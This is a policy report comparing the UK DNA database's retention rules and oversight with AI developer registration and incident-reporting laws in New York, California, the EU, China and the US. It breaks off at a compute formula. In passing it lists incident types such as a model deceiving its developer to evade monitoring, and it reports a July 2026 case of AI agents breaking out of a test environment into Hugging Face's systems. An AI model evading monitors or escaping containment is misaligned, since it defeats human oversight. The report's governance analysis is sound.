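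Meanwhile, the police kept following guidelines that allowed deletion only in exceptional cases. Two more men challenged the guidelines, and the UK Supreme Court ruled them unlawful by five to two in *R (GC) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2011). The majority noted that under the 2001 Act the police "may" keep samples, and held that Parliament had never required them to keep everything forever. The two dissenters thought Parliament had intended them to do so. The court ordered no deletions, because new legislation was already on its way.

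That legislation was the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which took effect in England and Wales on 31 October 2013. Some older accounts of the database, including parts of its Wikipedia article, still describe the earlier rules. For a person with no previous convictions, the main rules are now these:

| What happened | How long the police may keep the DNA profile |
|---|---|
| An adult's conviction for a recordable offence | indefinitely |
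| A first conviction under 18, for a minor offence | five years, or the length of any custodial sentence plus five years; indefinitely if the person reoffends in that time |
| A charge for a serious offence, without a conviction | three years, plus two more if a court agrees |
| An arrest for a serious offence, without a charge | the same, but only with the Biometrics Commissioner's consent |
| An arrest or charge for a minor offence, without a conviction | only until the case ends |

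Police can keep a person's DNA profile indefinitely after a conviction for a serious offence or a sentence of five years or more, even if the person is under 18. The Act also introduced the six-month limit on keeping samples, including those from convicted people. The limit prevents most genetic research on stored samples, but familial searching is still possible because it needs only the profiles.

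The new limits do not seem to have made the database less useful in the long run. In 2024/25, almost 66% of new crime-scene profiles matched someone already on the database, compared with 58% before the cutback. Laboratory methods and the choice of which crime scenes to examine have probably changed since then, so this is weak evidence that deletion was harmless. But the higher match rate is hard to reconcile with the claim that the police needed to keep the profiles of everyone they had ever arrested.

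### Gaughran and people with convictions

The 2012 Act left one blanket rule in place, the indefinite retention of convicted adults' profiles. A case from Northern Ireland tested a similar rule. Police in Newry arrested Fergus Gaughran for drink-driving in October 2008, and a court fined him £50 and banned him from driving for a year. His conviction became "spent" after five years, so he no longer had to disclose it in most circumstances, but the police intended to keep his DNA profile indefinitely. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that this was proportionate.

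In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the government's argument that the more data the police keep, the more crime they prevent. They said this argument would justify storing information on the whole population and their dead relatives. The government's own evidence also showed that convicted people were most likely to be convicted again within about two years, which hardly supports keeping their profiles forever.

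The judges objected that the police took no account of how serious the offence was or whether they still needed the profile, and that Gaughran had no realistic way to ask for a review. They did not forbid long retention as such. Only four of the 31 European states that the court surveyed kept profiles indefinitely after a minor conviction. Amankwaa and McCartney (2020), in *Drawing a line on data*, concluded that the ruling conflicts with the 2012 Act, which also allows indefinite retention for convicted adults.

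The history of the database suggests that a register which grows in stages is much easier to widen than to narrow. Parliament widened the database by amendment and met serious resistance only in 2003. The Human Genetics Commission pointed out that Parliament had never debated whether to establish it. The power to keep cleared people's DNA was in force for more than twelve years before limits on it took effect. Those limits exist because S and Marper took their case through four courts and could rely on a right to private life. That right may offer much less protection to a company on a register of training runs.

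## Who can add to, search and oversee the DNA database?

Police forces own the records in the DNA database, laboratories add them, and the Home Office runs the searches, formally on police instructions.

### From the police station to the match report

Suppose police in Leeds arrest a man for burglary. An officer takes a swab, seals it in a barcoded kit, and links it to the record of the man's arrest on the Police National Computer. The force then sends the kit to a laboratory. Under data protection law, the chief constable is now a "controller" of the man's DNA data, someone who decides what the data are for and how others may handle them.

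The laboratory does not normally learn whose DNA it has. The Forensic Information Databases Service (2026), the Home Office unit that runs the database, sets out the rules in *The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board Policy for Access and Use*. Commercial laboratories work from the barcode and give each sample a second number, so that they can break the link to the person if the database later deletes that person's profile. Staff may use the sample only to produce a profile, check quality and run extra tests for the current case. They must destroy it within 16 weeks of receiving it, unless the police need it as evidence.

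In January 2026 six organisations had approval to submit profiles. Three were companies (Eurofins, Cellmark and Key Forensic Services), two were the public laboratories of Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the sixth was the Metropolitan Police's forensic service.

The laboratory sends the finished profile to the Home Office's computer system, which accepts submissions day and night. The system takes the man's details from the Police National Computer and compares his profile with the stored crime-scene profiles. If one matches, the police receive a report and must decide themselves what to do about it, because the policy forbids decisions based solely on automated processing.

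Legally, the record still belongs to the force that took the swab. Under the governance rules of the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2022), the force is joint controller with the senior officer whom the National Police Chiefs' Council nominates to the Board. The Home Office unit and the laboratory are only "processors", which handle data on a controller's behalf. The police also own the swab in the laboratory's freezer, according to the Police Foundation.

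Only 32 vetted staff had access to the database in March 2025, according to the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board, and none of them were police officers. The national fingerprint database, which the same Board oversees, had 1,432 active users in fingerprint bureaux, and another 14,361 people used the scanners that feed it. The difference probably has more to do with speed than with privacy. Police need fingerprints within minutes to check a detainee's identity, whereas a DNA swab has to go to a laboratory anyway. The system also searches every new DNA profile automatically, so officers lose little by not having access.

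Police in other countries can also search the database without seeing the records. Under the Prüm arrangement, the UK and the 27 EU states first compare anonymous profiles, and the result is only "hit" or "no hit". They share names and police intelligence after someone has verified the match. In 2024/25 the UK sent EU states information on 798 people this way and received information on 941.

### What accreditation demands and what it permits

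The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the national body that checks whether laboratories and other inspectors are competent. Its *Accreditation for suppliers to the UK National DNA Database* (2023) applies ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, to DNA profiling. Laboratories that supply the database must also follow the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice and technical requirements from the Home Office unit.

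To be accredited, a laboratory has to document every step from receiving a sample to reporting a result, and show by experiment that its methods work. It must also take part in proficiency tests, in which it analyses samples whose correct profiles the organisers know, or in similar comparisons with other laboratories. The tests continue after accreditation, and some are undeclared, so staff cannot tell whether an ordinary-looking sample is a test. Managers should rotate the declared tests so that everyone who analyses DNA eventually takes one.

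UKAS assesses each laboratory every year. Its assessors pick samples at random and trace them through the whole analysis, and someone from the Home Office unit may join them. A laboratory must tell UKAS and the unit when it plans to change its premises, equipment, methods or key staff.

Before a laboratory can add to the database, UKAS must accredit it as competent, and the Home Office unit and the Strategy Board must approve its work for the database. UKAS and the Home Office unit can suspend a laboratory that performs badly in the proficiency tests until its results improve, and the Board can withdraw its approval.

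An approved laboratory may submit profiles, request certain defined searches and receive the results. For example, it can request a one-off search when a crime-scene profile is too incomplete to load. The Home Office unit ran 6,665 of these searches in 2024/25, and 5,033 produced a match. Each familial search, which looks for an offender's relatives, needs approval from the Board's chair or a deputy, and there were only 39 that year. The permitted purposes are also limited. For example, nobody may use the database to settle a civil paternity dispute.

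The laboratories do not inspect the database or audit the police. They cannot tell whether an arrest was lawful or whether the swab came from the person named on the form.

The second gap is visible in the error figures, because most of the errors the checks caught came from the stage before any laboratory was involved. In 2024/25 routine checks found 212 cases in which a police force had mishandled a sample or record, and four in which a laboratory had. Laboratories also misread part of a profile in 17 cases. If an officer puts two men's swabs in each other's bags, the laboratory will measure both correctly and the database will attach each profile to the wrong man. The Board knew of no miscarriage of justice from these errors, and 212 is only about 0.06% of the records from individuals that laboratories loaded that year.

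This suggests that accrediting whoever measures the computing power would solve only part of the problem for a register of training runs. Somebody would also have to check that the measurement belonged to the run named in the entry and that the company had not left out part of the run.

Some errors can be found only by someone with access to the whole database. The Home Office unit compares crime-scene profiles with those of police officers, laboratory staff and others who might have contaminated the evidence, which led to the deletion of 184 crime-scene records in 2024/25. It also looks for pairs of profiles that differ in only one or two values. Some of these pairs come from brothers or from chance, but others come from a misread number. Laboratories amended 257 records after such checks that year, and one correction gave Suffolk Police a new suspect in a sexual offence.

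### The Forensic Science Service and its rivals

The laboratories were less separate from the database at first, when the Forensic Science Service both ran the database, as its "custodian", and sold DNA profiling to the police.

The custodian had a serious conflict of interest because it competed with other laboratories for police contracts. It set the technical standards, decided whether a rival was good enough to load profiles, and monitored errors at every laboratory, including its own. It could gain work by being strict with a competitor, and it could lose customers by reporting its own mistakes. Even if the custodian never abused its position, a laboratory that failed to win approval could not know whether the reason was scientific or commercial.

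The government separated the two roles in the mid-2000s, while turning the Forensic Science Service into a company. From 2007 the National Policing Improvement Agency, a central body that supported police forces, was responsible for the database. The Home Office took over on 1 October 2012. According to the National DNA Database Strategy Board's 2012–13 annual report, the database and the people working on it stayed the same.

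The Forensic Science Service had closed that March. Its work went to private companies and police laboratories, according to the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board. This created a new overlap between supplier and user. The Metropolitan Police can now take a sample, profile it in its own laboratory and receive the match report. It also runs a separate DNA database for counter-terrorism. The new overlap is less of a problem than the old arrangement, because the Metropolitan Police does not decide which other laboratories may load profiles, and UKAS inspects its laboratory like any other. But a police laboratory is less independent of the investigation than an outside company.

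The Home Office, for its part, has no laboratory to favour. It does now run a database that it also helps to oversee.

### The Strategy Board

Since October 2013 the Home Secretary has had a legal duty to arrange for a National DNA Database Strategy Board, though a board had already existed for years. The duty comes from section 63AB, which the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 added to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Board must issue guidance on destroying DNA profiles, and chief constables in England and Wales must follow it. The Board must also report every year to the Home Secretary, who publishes the report but may leave out anything that would harm national security or the public interest if published.

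Section 63AB does not specify who should sit on the Board. The three-party structure comes from the governance rules, which the Home Secretary can amend in writing with 14 days' notice to the members. The three core members are:

- the National Police Chiefs' Council, for the police as the main users of the database;
- the Home Office, for the Home Secretary;
- the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, for the elected officials who set local policing priorities and hold forces to account.

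Only the police chiefs, the Home Office and the commissioners can vote on the Board. They are supposed to decide unanimously, but if they cannot, each has one vote, so the police chiefs and the Home Office could presumably outvote the commissioners. All three must be present for a strategic decision. The Board meets at least four times a year and publishes its minutes.

Together, the statute and the rules let the Board decide who may have access to the database and for what purposes, approve laboratories, and consider requests to use the data for research after taking ethical advice. Its latest annual report, published in December 2025, covers the year to March 2025. It gives match rates, deletions and errors by type of organisation, and the £4.4 million cost of running the DNA, fingerprint and footwear services, excluding IT.

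The police chiefs appoint the chair, although the board's core members can remove the chair. According to the government's page on the *Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board*, the chair is Assistant Chief Constable Simon Wilson, who also heads the Serious Crime Directorate for Kent and Essex. The chair or a deputy approves familial searches and any request outside normal policy. The decision on the most intrusive kind of search therefore rests with a senior officer who is likely to understand the request well but is hardly disinterested, because he is responsible for similar investigations.

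The Board has little control over DNA searches outside its own databases. Some detectives abroad have found suspects through commercial genealogy websites, where people upload their DNA to trace relatives. The police chiefs' working group on homicide does not endorse this as standard practice in the UK, but a detective who decides to try it is asked only to notify the chairs of that group and of the Board.

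The Board's remit has grown, much as the database has. Section 63AB mentions only DNA. The Board took on fingerprints in 2016/17, and its 2022 rules state an intention to amend the law "when an opportunity arises". In September 2022 the Board agreed that it should also govern a new national collection of custody photographs. By early 2026 the Home Office was building a facial-matching service for the collection, though police could not yet search it.

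### The outside checks

Several other bodies watch the database or the people who supply it. Their powers vary a good deal.

| Body | What it examines | Relationship to the Home Office | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee | ethical effects of biometrics, forensics and large data sets | advises Home Office ministers | advise |
| Biometrics Commissioner | how police keep and use DNA and fingerprints | appointed by the Home Secretary, but independent of government | refuse some police requests to keep the DNA of people never charged |
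| Forensic Science Regulator | scientific quality | appointed by the Home Secretary | set and enforce a code of practice |
| Information Commissioner | data protection | regulates the Home Office and the police like other public bodies | demand access logs and impose penalties |

The ethics body began in 2007 as a group devoted to the DNA database and became the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group in 2017. The present committee replaced it in 2025. DNA became a smaller part of the work with each change. The chair of the 2017 group had a non-voting seat on the Board, and the government's list of Board members still names that group.

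The Biometrics Commissioner is the only one of the four whose job includes deciding whether the police may keep a particular person's profile. The Commissioner also reviews the material that police keep on national security grounds. The Commissioner's reports have been slow to appear. In March 2026 the Board's supplementary document still gave the 2023–24 report as the latest.

The Forensic Science Regulator's code is compulsory for the laboratories. The law also counts running a forensic database as a forensic science activity, but in March 2026 the code did not yet apply to it, so the Home Office unit that judged the laboratories' work did not have to meet the Regulator's standard. The Board's policy does list international standards for the unit, covering quality management, IT services and information security. The Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) went to Parliament in July 2026 and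 covers the year to July 2025.

The Information Commissioner attends the Board as an observer. The police, the laboratories and the Home Office unit must all log who consulted or disclosed personal data, when and why, and give the Commissioner the logs on request. Members of the Board have also committed to helping parliamentary committees and the government's chief auditor with any inspection of the database. The inspecting bodies' powers do not depend on the laboratories and are separate from the accreditation that lets a laboratory add to the database.

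### Is the Board independent?

The Human Genetics Commission had been asking for independent oversight since its first report in 2002, and was not satisfied when some of its members joined the Board. In 2009 it recommended that an independent body oversee how the database was managed and used, and work as openly as policing allowed. It wanted a second independent body to hear appeals from people whom a chief constable had refused to remove from the database. It also thought the ethics group should have paid members, a stronger secretariat and more independence from the Home Office.

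The government eventually responded with the 2012 Act, which gave the Board a legal basis, required published rules and reports, and created the Biometrics Commissioner. These were real improvements, particularly the Commissioner's power to say no. But the police and the Home Office kept control of the Board, and the ethics body still advises Home Office ministers.

In 2012 the ethics group again asked for more lay members in the Board's governance, in the interest of transparency. The official reply was that the Board's governance structure "will be published and laid before Parliament". This addressed transparency but added no lay members. Under the 2022 rules, additional members can attend and advise but still cannot vote.

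The government did not create the appeals body either. People who want the police to delete their profile early must apply to the force that holds it. The Board's guidance suggests grounds, such as a proven alibi or a malicious accusation, but the chief officer decides. In 2024/25 only 556 deletions of individuals' records were made under this guidance, well under 1% of the total.

There is a reasonable case for letting the database's users run it. The police know what they need from it, they are legally responsible for the records, and a board without them might make rules that are unworkable in a busy custody suite. Non-voting members can object in meetings, and the minutes may make their objections public. The system seems to work well on technical quality, judging by its low error rates and the board's willingness to publish them.

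Independence matters more when the question is how much data the police should hold or what they should be able to do with it. On those questions, two of the Board's three voting members have an obvious interest in a larger and more useful database. The history supports this, since the 2012 cutback followed a defeat in the European Court of Human Rights and a change of government. The Board is best understood as joint management by the database's sponsor and its main users, with outside advisers attending.

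The police and crime commissioners are the partial exception, because they do not investigate crimes and voters can remove them. The governance rules describe their association as the member that makes the Board accountable to the public. This accountability is weak, because people rarely choose a commissioner for their views on DNA profiles, but the other two core members have no comparable link to voters.

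The government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners. There are 37 of them across most of England and Wales, according to the Institute for Government's *The abolition of police and crime commissioners*. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, called them "a failed experiment". The Home Office plans to abolish the posts in 2028 and hand their role to mayors or local councils, and the King's Speech of May 2026 confirmed the plan. The commissioners' association has warned that the wider police reforms could weaken democratic accountability, as reported in Police Professional's *PCCs warn police reforms risk weakening democratic accountability* (2026).

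The Board's rules give the association's seat to "any successor body", but there may not be an obvious one. If the seat stayed empty, the Board could not take strategic decisions, because it needs all three core members present. The Home Secretary could fix that by rewriting the rules, but the new rules would not have to give the public a seat.

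## What must AI developers register or report, now and under pending bills?

None of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union and China creates a list of training runs. New York is about to register developers, the EU collects notices about models, and China makes companies file the AI services they offer to the public. The US government required companies to report on their training runs for about a year, until January 2025. Two pending bills, one in New York and one in Congress, would let officials learn much more about what happens inside AI companies, though neither seems to create a list of runs.

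### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

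The duty to register falls only on "large frontier developers". As Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, these are developers of frontier models whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, which is section 1428 of the code, such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give:

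- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering official inquiries.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many have none. Both must renew their statements every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the reported information changes materially.

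Nothing on this list requires the company to disclose its training compute, its training runs or even the names of its models. If a registered developer started three enormous runs in 2027, it would have nothing new to file as long as its owners, addresses and contacts stayed the same. New York's register will be roughly like a DNA database that held only the names and addresses of arrested people, which would be of little use.

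However, New York could probably add compute figures to the statement without new legislation. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a separate section on rulemaking.

That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened an online registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. It charges them pro rata shares of its costs, but section 1428 does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Neither the law nor the state's announcement names the companies covered, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*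 (2026) predicts that they will include OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chip Dispatch's headline also mentions fines of $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations, but those are the Act's general penalties. Under section 1428, a company that fails to register or to correct false information faces a much smaller penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs, after notice and a hearing. A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The Act's other penalties may also apply.

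The stronger incentive is probably the ban on developing or deploying a frontier model without a current statement. Hadfield and colleagues relied on the same rule. New York's published list would also let customers check whether a developer has registered. The state has some capacity to pursue companies that don't register. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

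### Incident reports in New York and California

Registration is a small part of the RAISE Act, which mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Such incidents include a company losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury.

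Incident reports are short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so outsiders will see the list of developers but not the reports. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange these reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

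California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires nearly the same publications and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, which the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* compares unfavorably with New York's 72 hours. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

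California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies the law covers. This may be easy while there are only a handful and most are famous, but it gets harder if a less familiar company passes 10^26 FLOP. A register of developers, even one with as little detail as New York's, at least gives officials a list of companies to ask when no incident reports arrive.

### The EU's notices about models

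The European Union comes closest to an early record of large training runs, because Article 52 of the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP compute threshold. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means a compute figure or an estimate.

The two-week period for giving notice can start as soon as a company knows that its model will meet the threshold. A company with 50,000 chips could complete such a run in about six days. If the period started only when the run crossed the threshold, many notices would arrive after training had finished.

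A company may argue in its notice that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the amount of compute used to train it. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if no one has notified it about the model. Companies must keep technical documentation that covers the compute and time used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list does not have to include the compute figures.

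This is still a register of models. The threshold applies to the total compute behind a model, so a company that trains a model in several runs does not have to file a separate notice for each. The Act also concerns models that companies place on the EU market, so a company outside the EU that trained a very large model purely for its own use might have nothing to notify.

The notification duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It did not postpone the notification duty, which covers large general-purpose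 models, a separate category.

For a company with a turnover of €500 million, the largest possible EU fine is €15 million. A similar company in New York would owe $365,000 if it went a year without registering. Based on penalties alone, companies would take the EU's duty far more seriously.

### China's filings for public services

China has much more experience than New York or the EU in making AI companies file before they launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year, and the number has grown considerably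 since.

The regulator publishes the names of the services and the companies behind them. The filing requirement has no compute threshold, so a small model that writes news summaries may need a filing while a very large one used only inside a company does not. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can use a simpler registration process.

What China checks is mostly content. Technical requirements issued in February 2024, since followed by a national standard, describe the tests:

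- The company checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 98% must be acceptable.
- It draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it is supposed to refuse.

These tests check for risks such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that challenges the political system. The company carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and officials can test the service before they accept the filing.

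The Chinese system shows that a government can process hundreds of compulsory AI filings and examine each one substantively. It is much weaker evidence that a government can keep track of training. Companies do not have to file until they want to open a service to the public, by which time the model already exists, and they can meet every requirement without reporting how much compute they used.

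### The American duty to report training runs

The United States briefly required companies to report large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies developing or planning to develop a model above 10^26 FLOP had to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected it against theft and sabotage, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of certain safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

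Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The government could therefore have learned about large runs from both developers and cluster owners, which are often different companies. If a cluster in Texas was big enough for a frontier run and nobody had declared one, officials would have had a reason to ask. The registration duties in New York, the EU and China don't require reports from cluster owners.

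In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the order's reporting requirement permanent. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned one within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Officials expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Wilfully ignoring the duty could have been a crime under the Defense Production Act, punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000.

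This proposal is the closest any of these jurisdictions has come to a government register of large training runs. A small number of companies would have had to report runs before they began and give regular updates. The department never finalised it, and the duty to report ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

The DNA database rests on Acts of Parliament, which have proved hard to reverse, whereas the American reporting duty depended on an order that the next president could cancel with a signature. Legislation takes longer to pass than an order takes to issue, but companies are more likely to make reporting routine if they expect the duty to remain in force after an election.

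### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could give a federal register a firmer legal basis. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

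The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers. Every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, is a frontier developer. Those with more money have more duties:

| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the same period | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | publish transparency reports; report incidents |
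| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | also register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The bill's registration section closely follows New York's, including the 5% and 50% ownership rules and the three contacts. The differences are that companies would renew every year, list all their US offices, and pay $10,000 a day ($3.65 million a year) for failing to register. The bill also sets a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating the same part of the Act, but it is not entirely clear whether prosecutors could use it against an unregistered company. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would keep the register and publish the list of companies.

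Like New York's section 1428, the federal registration section does not require companies to report compute figures or list their training runs. The transparency reports wouldn't supply this information either. They cover things such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, and are due only when the company makes the model available to others.

The registration deadline is also too late. A company would have to register within a year of the law's enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. If the law has been in force for some years, a company that already meets the financial tests would qualify on the day it starts its first run of 10^26 FLOP. On 50,000 chips, that run would take about 58 days, so the company could finish training about a month before it had to register. Ninety days is reasonable for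 hiring an auditor, but too long for filling in a form that needs only a name, some addresses and a list of owners.

The bill does more about companies' use of unreleased models, which the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed would not have covered at all. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. These include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

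Only officials who needed the information would have access to these reports, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. Congress would get an annual report with anonymised totals from 2028.

The strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

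The government would therefore have the power to stop a training run, but no general right to be told that one had begun. It might find out from an incident report or from the outside organisations that assess the largest companies. Those organisations must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. For a company in the middle tier, officials could easily learn about a dangerous run only after something had gone wrong. Requiring a short notice at the start of each run would add little to the bill's existing requirements.

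The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names as targets the laws of California and New York, and Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. The bill does not explicitly list registration among the barred subjects, but New York's register would have little purpose alongside a nearly identical federal one.

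### RAISE Act 2.0

New York legislators are trying to strengthen their own law before it takes effect. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, Senate Bill S10731, at the end of October 2026. It was in the Senate Rules Committee in early November, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. New York's two-year legislative term finishes at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

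StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on developing them over three years. The aim is to include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. For example, the bill would cover a laboratory that had spent $2 billion on training and sold nothing. The present RAISE Act would not require that laboratory to register, because it has no revenue. Neither would the FRONTIER Act, which combines its $1 billion spending test with a revenue test of $50 million.

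Covered companies would report every quarter on their computing resources and how much of their AI research they have automated. They would have to notify the state within 72 hours if risk or automated research increased significantly. State-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices, and the companies would have to assess their risks every 90 days. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones.

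DIGIT could also limit the computing resources that a developer uses for training or automated research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. This power would be much harder to use without the quarterly reports, because an official who orders a company to halve its training compute has to know how much it was using. In this respect RAISE Act 2.0 is better designed than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop development without collecting regular information about it.

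Depending on how the state designs the form, the quarterly reports could still fall short of a register of runs. A company's total computing resources include chips used to answer customers' questions and run small experiments. If a company reported 200,000 chips in March and 300,000 in June, the state would know that the company had more chips, but not whether it had carried out one huge run or forty modest ones.

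Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, supports the bill because much of what regulators know comes from voluntary disclosure or from employees who sometimes risk their careers. He cites a July 2026 incident when a swarm of AI agents broke out of a company's internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information. The incident is a strong argument for examiners with legal powers but a weaker one for registration, since nobody needed a register to discover which company was involved.

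A Senate bill, S. 2938, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would collect more information. Its central requirement, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that developers give the Department of Energy information about an advanced system before deploying it, including the training data, architecture and model parameters. With the parameters, the government could test the model directly, but it would also have to protect a collection of the world's most valuable AI models from theft.

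### The regimes compared

A register of training runs most needs the compute used and the dates of each run. Of the duties now in law, only the EU's requires the compute figure, and it does so per model rather than per run.

| Regime and status | Who files | What they file, and when | Who sees it | Penalty | What it lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act; registration due by 1 January 2027 | developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million | names, addresses, owners and contacts; every two years or on a material change | DIGIT; the public, except for contacts | $1,000 a day | developers |
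| California, SB 53; in force | developers above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for large ones | incident reports, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of internal-use risks | state officials | up to $1 million per violation | no register |
| EU AI Act; fines possible since August 2026 | providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | evidence that the model meets the threshold; within two weeks of meeting it or knowing that it will | the Commission; the public sees a list of models | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | models |
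| China, Interim Measures; in force | companies offering public services that could influence opinion | a security assessment, mostly of content; before launch | the internet regulator; the public sees a list of services | warnings, correction orders or suspension of the service | services |
| US executive order and proposed rule; revoked January 2025, never finalised | developers above 10^26 FLOP; owners of large clusters | current and planned runs, security and test results; quarterly under the proposed rule | the Commerce Department | up to $10,000 or a year in prison | runs and clusters |
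| FRONTIER Act; in House committees when last recorded | developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | names, addresses, owners and contacts; yearly or on a material change | the Commerce Department; the public, except for contacts | $10,000 a day | developers |
| RAISE Act 2.0; in a state Senate committee in November 2026 | frontier developers with spending over $1 billion in three years | computing resources and automated research; quarterly | DIGIT | up to $1 million a day, then $3 million | developers' activities |
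| S. 2938; pending in the US Senate | developers of systems above 10^26 FLOP | data, architecture and parameters; before deployment | the Department of Energy | at least $1 million a day | models |

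## How is the computing power of a training run counted?

Developers calculate a model's training compute because no instrument measures it directly. They use either the size of the model and its training data or the number of chips and how long they ran.

### The two formulas

The model-based formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

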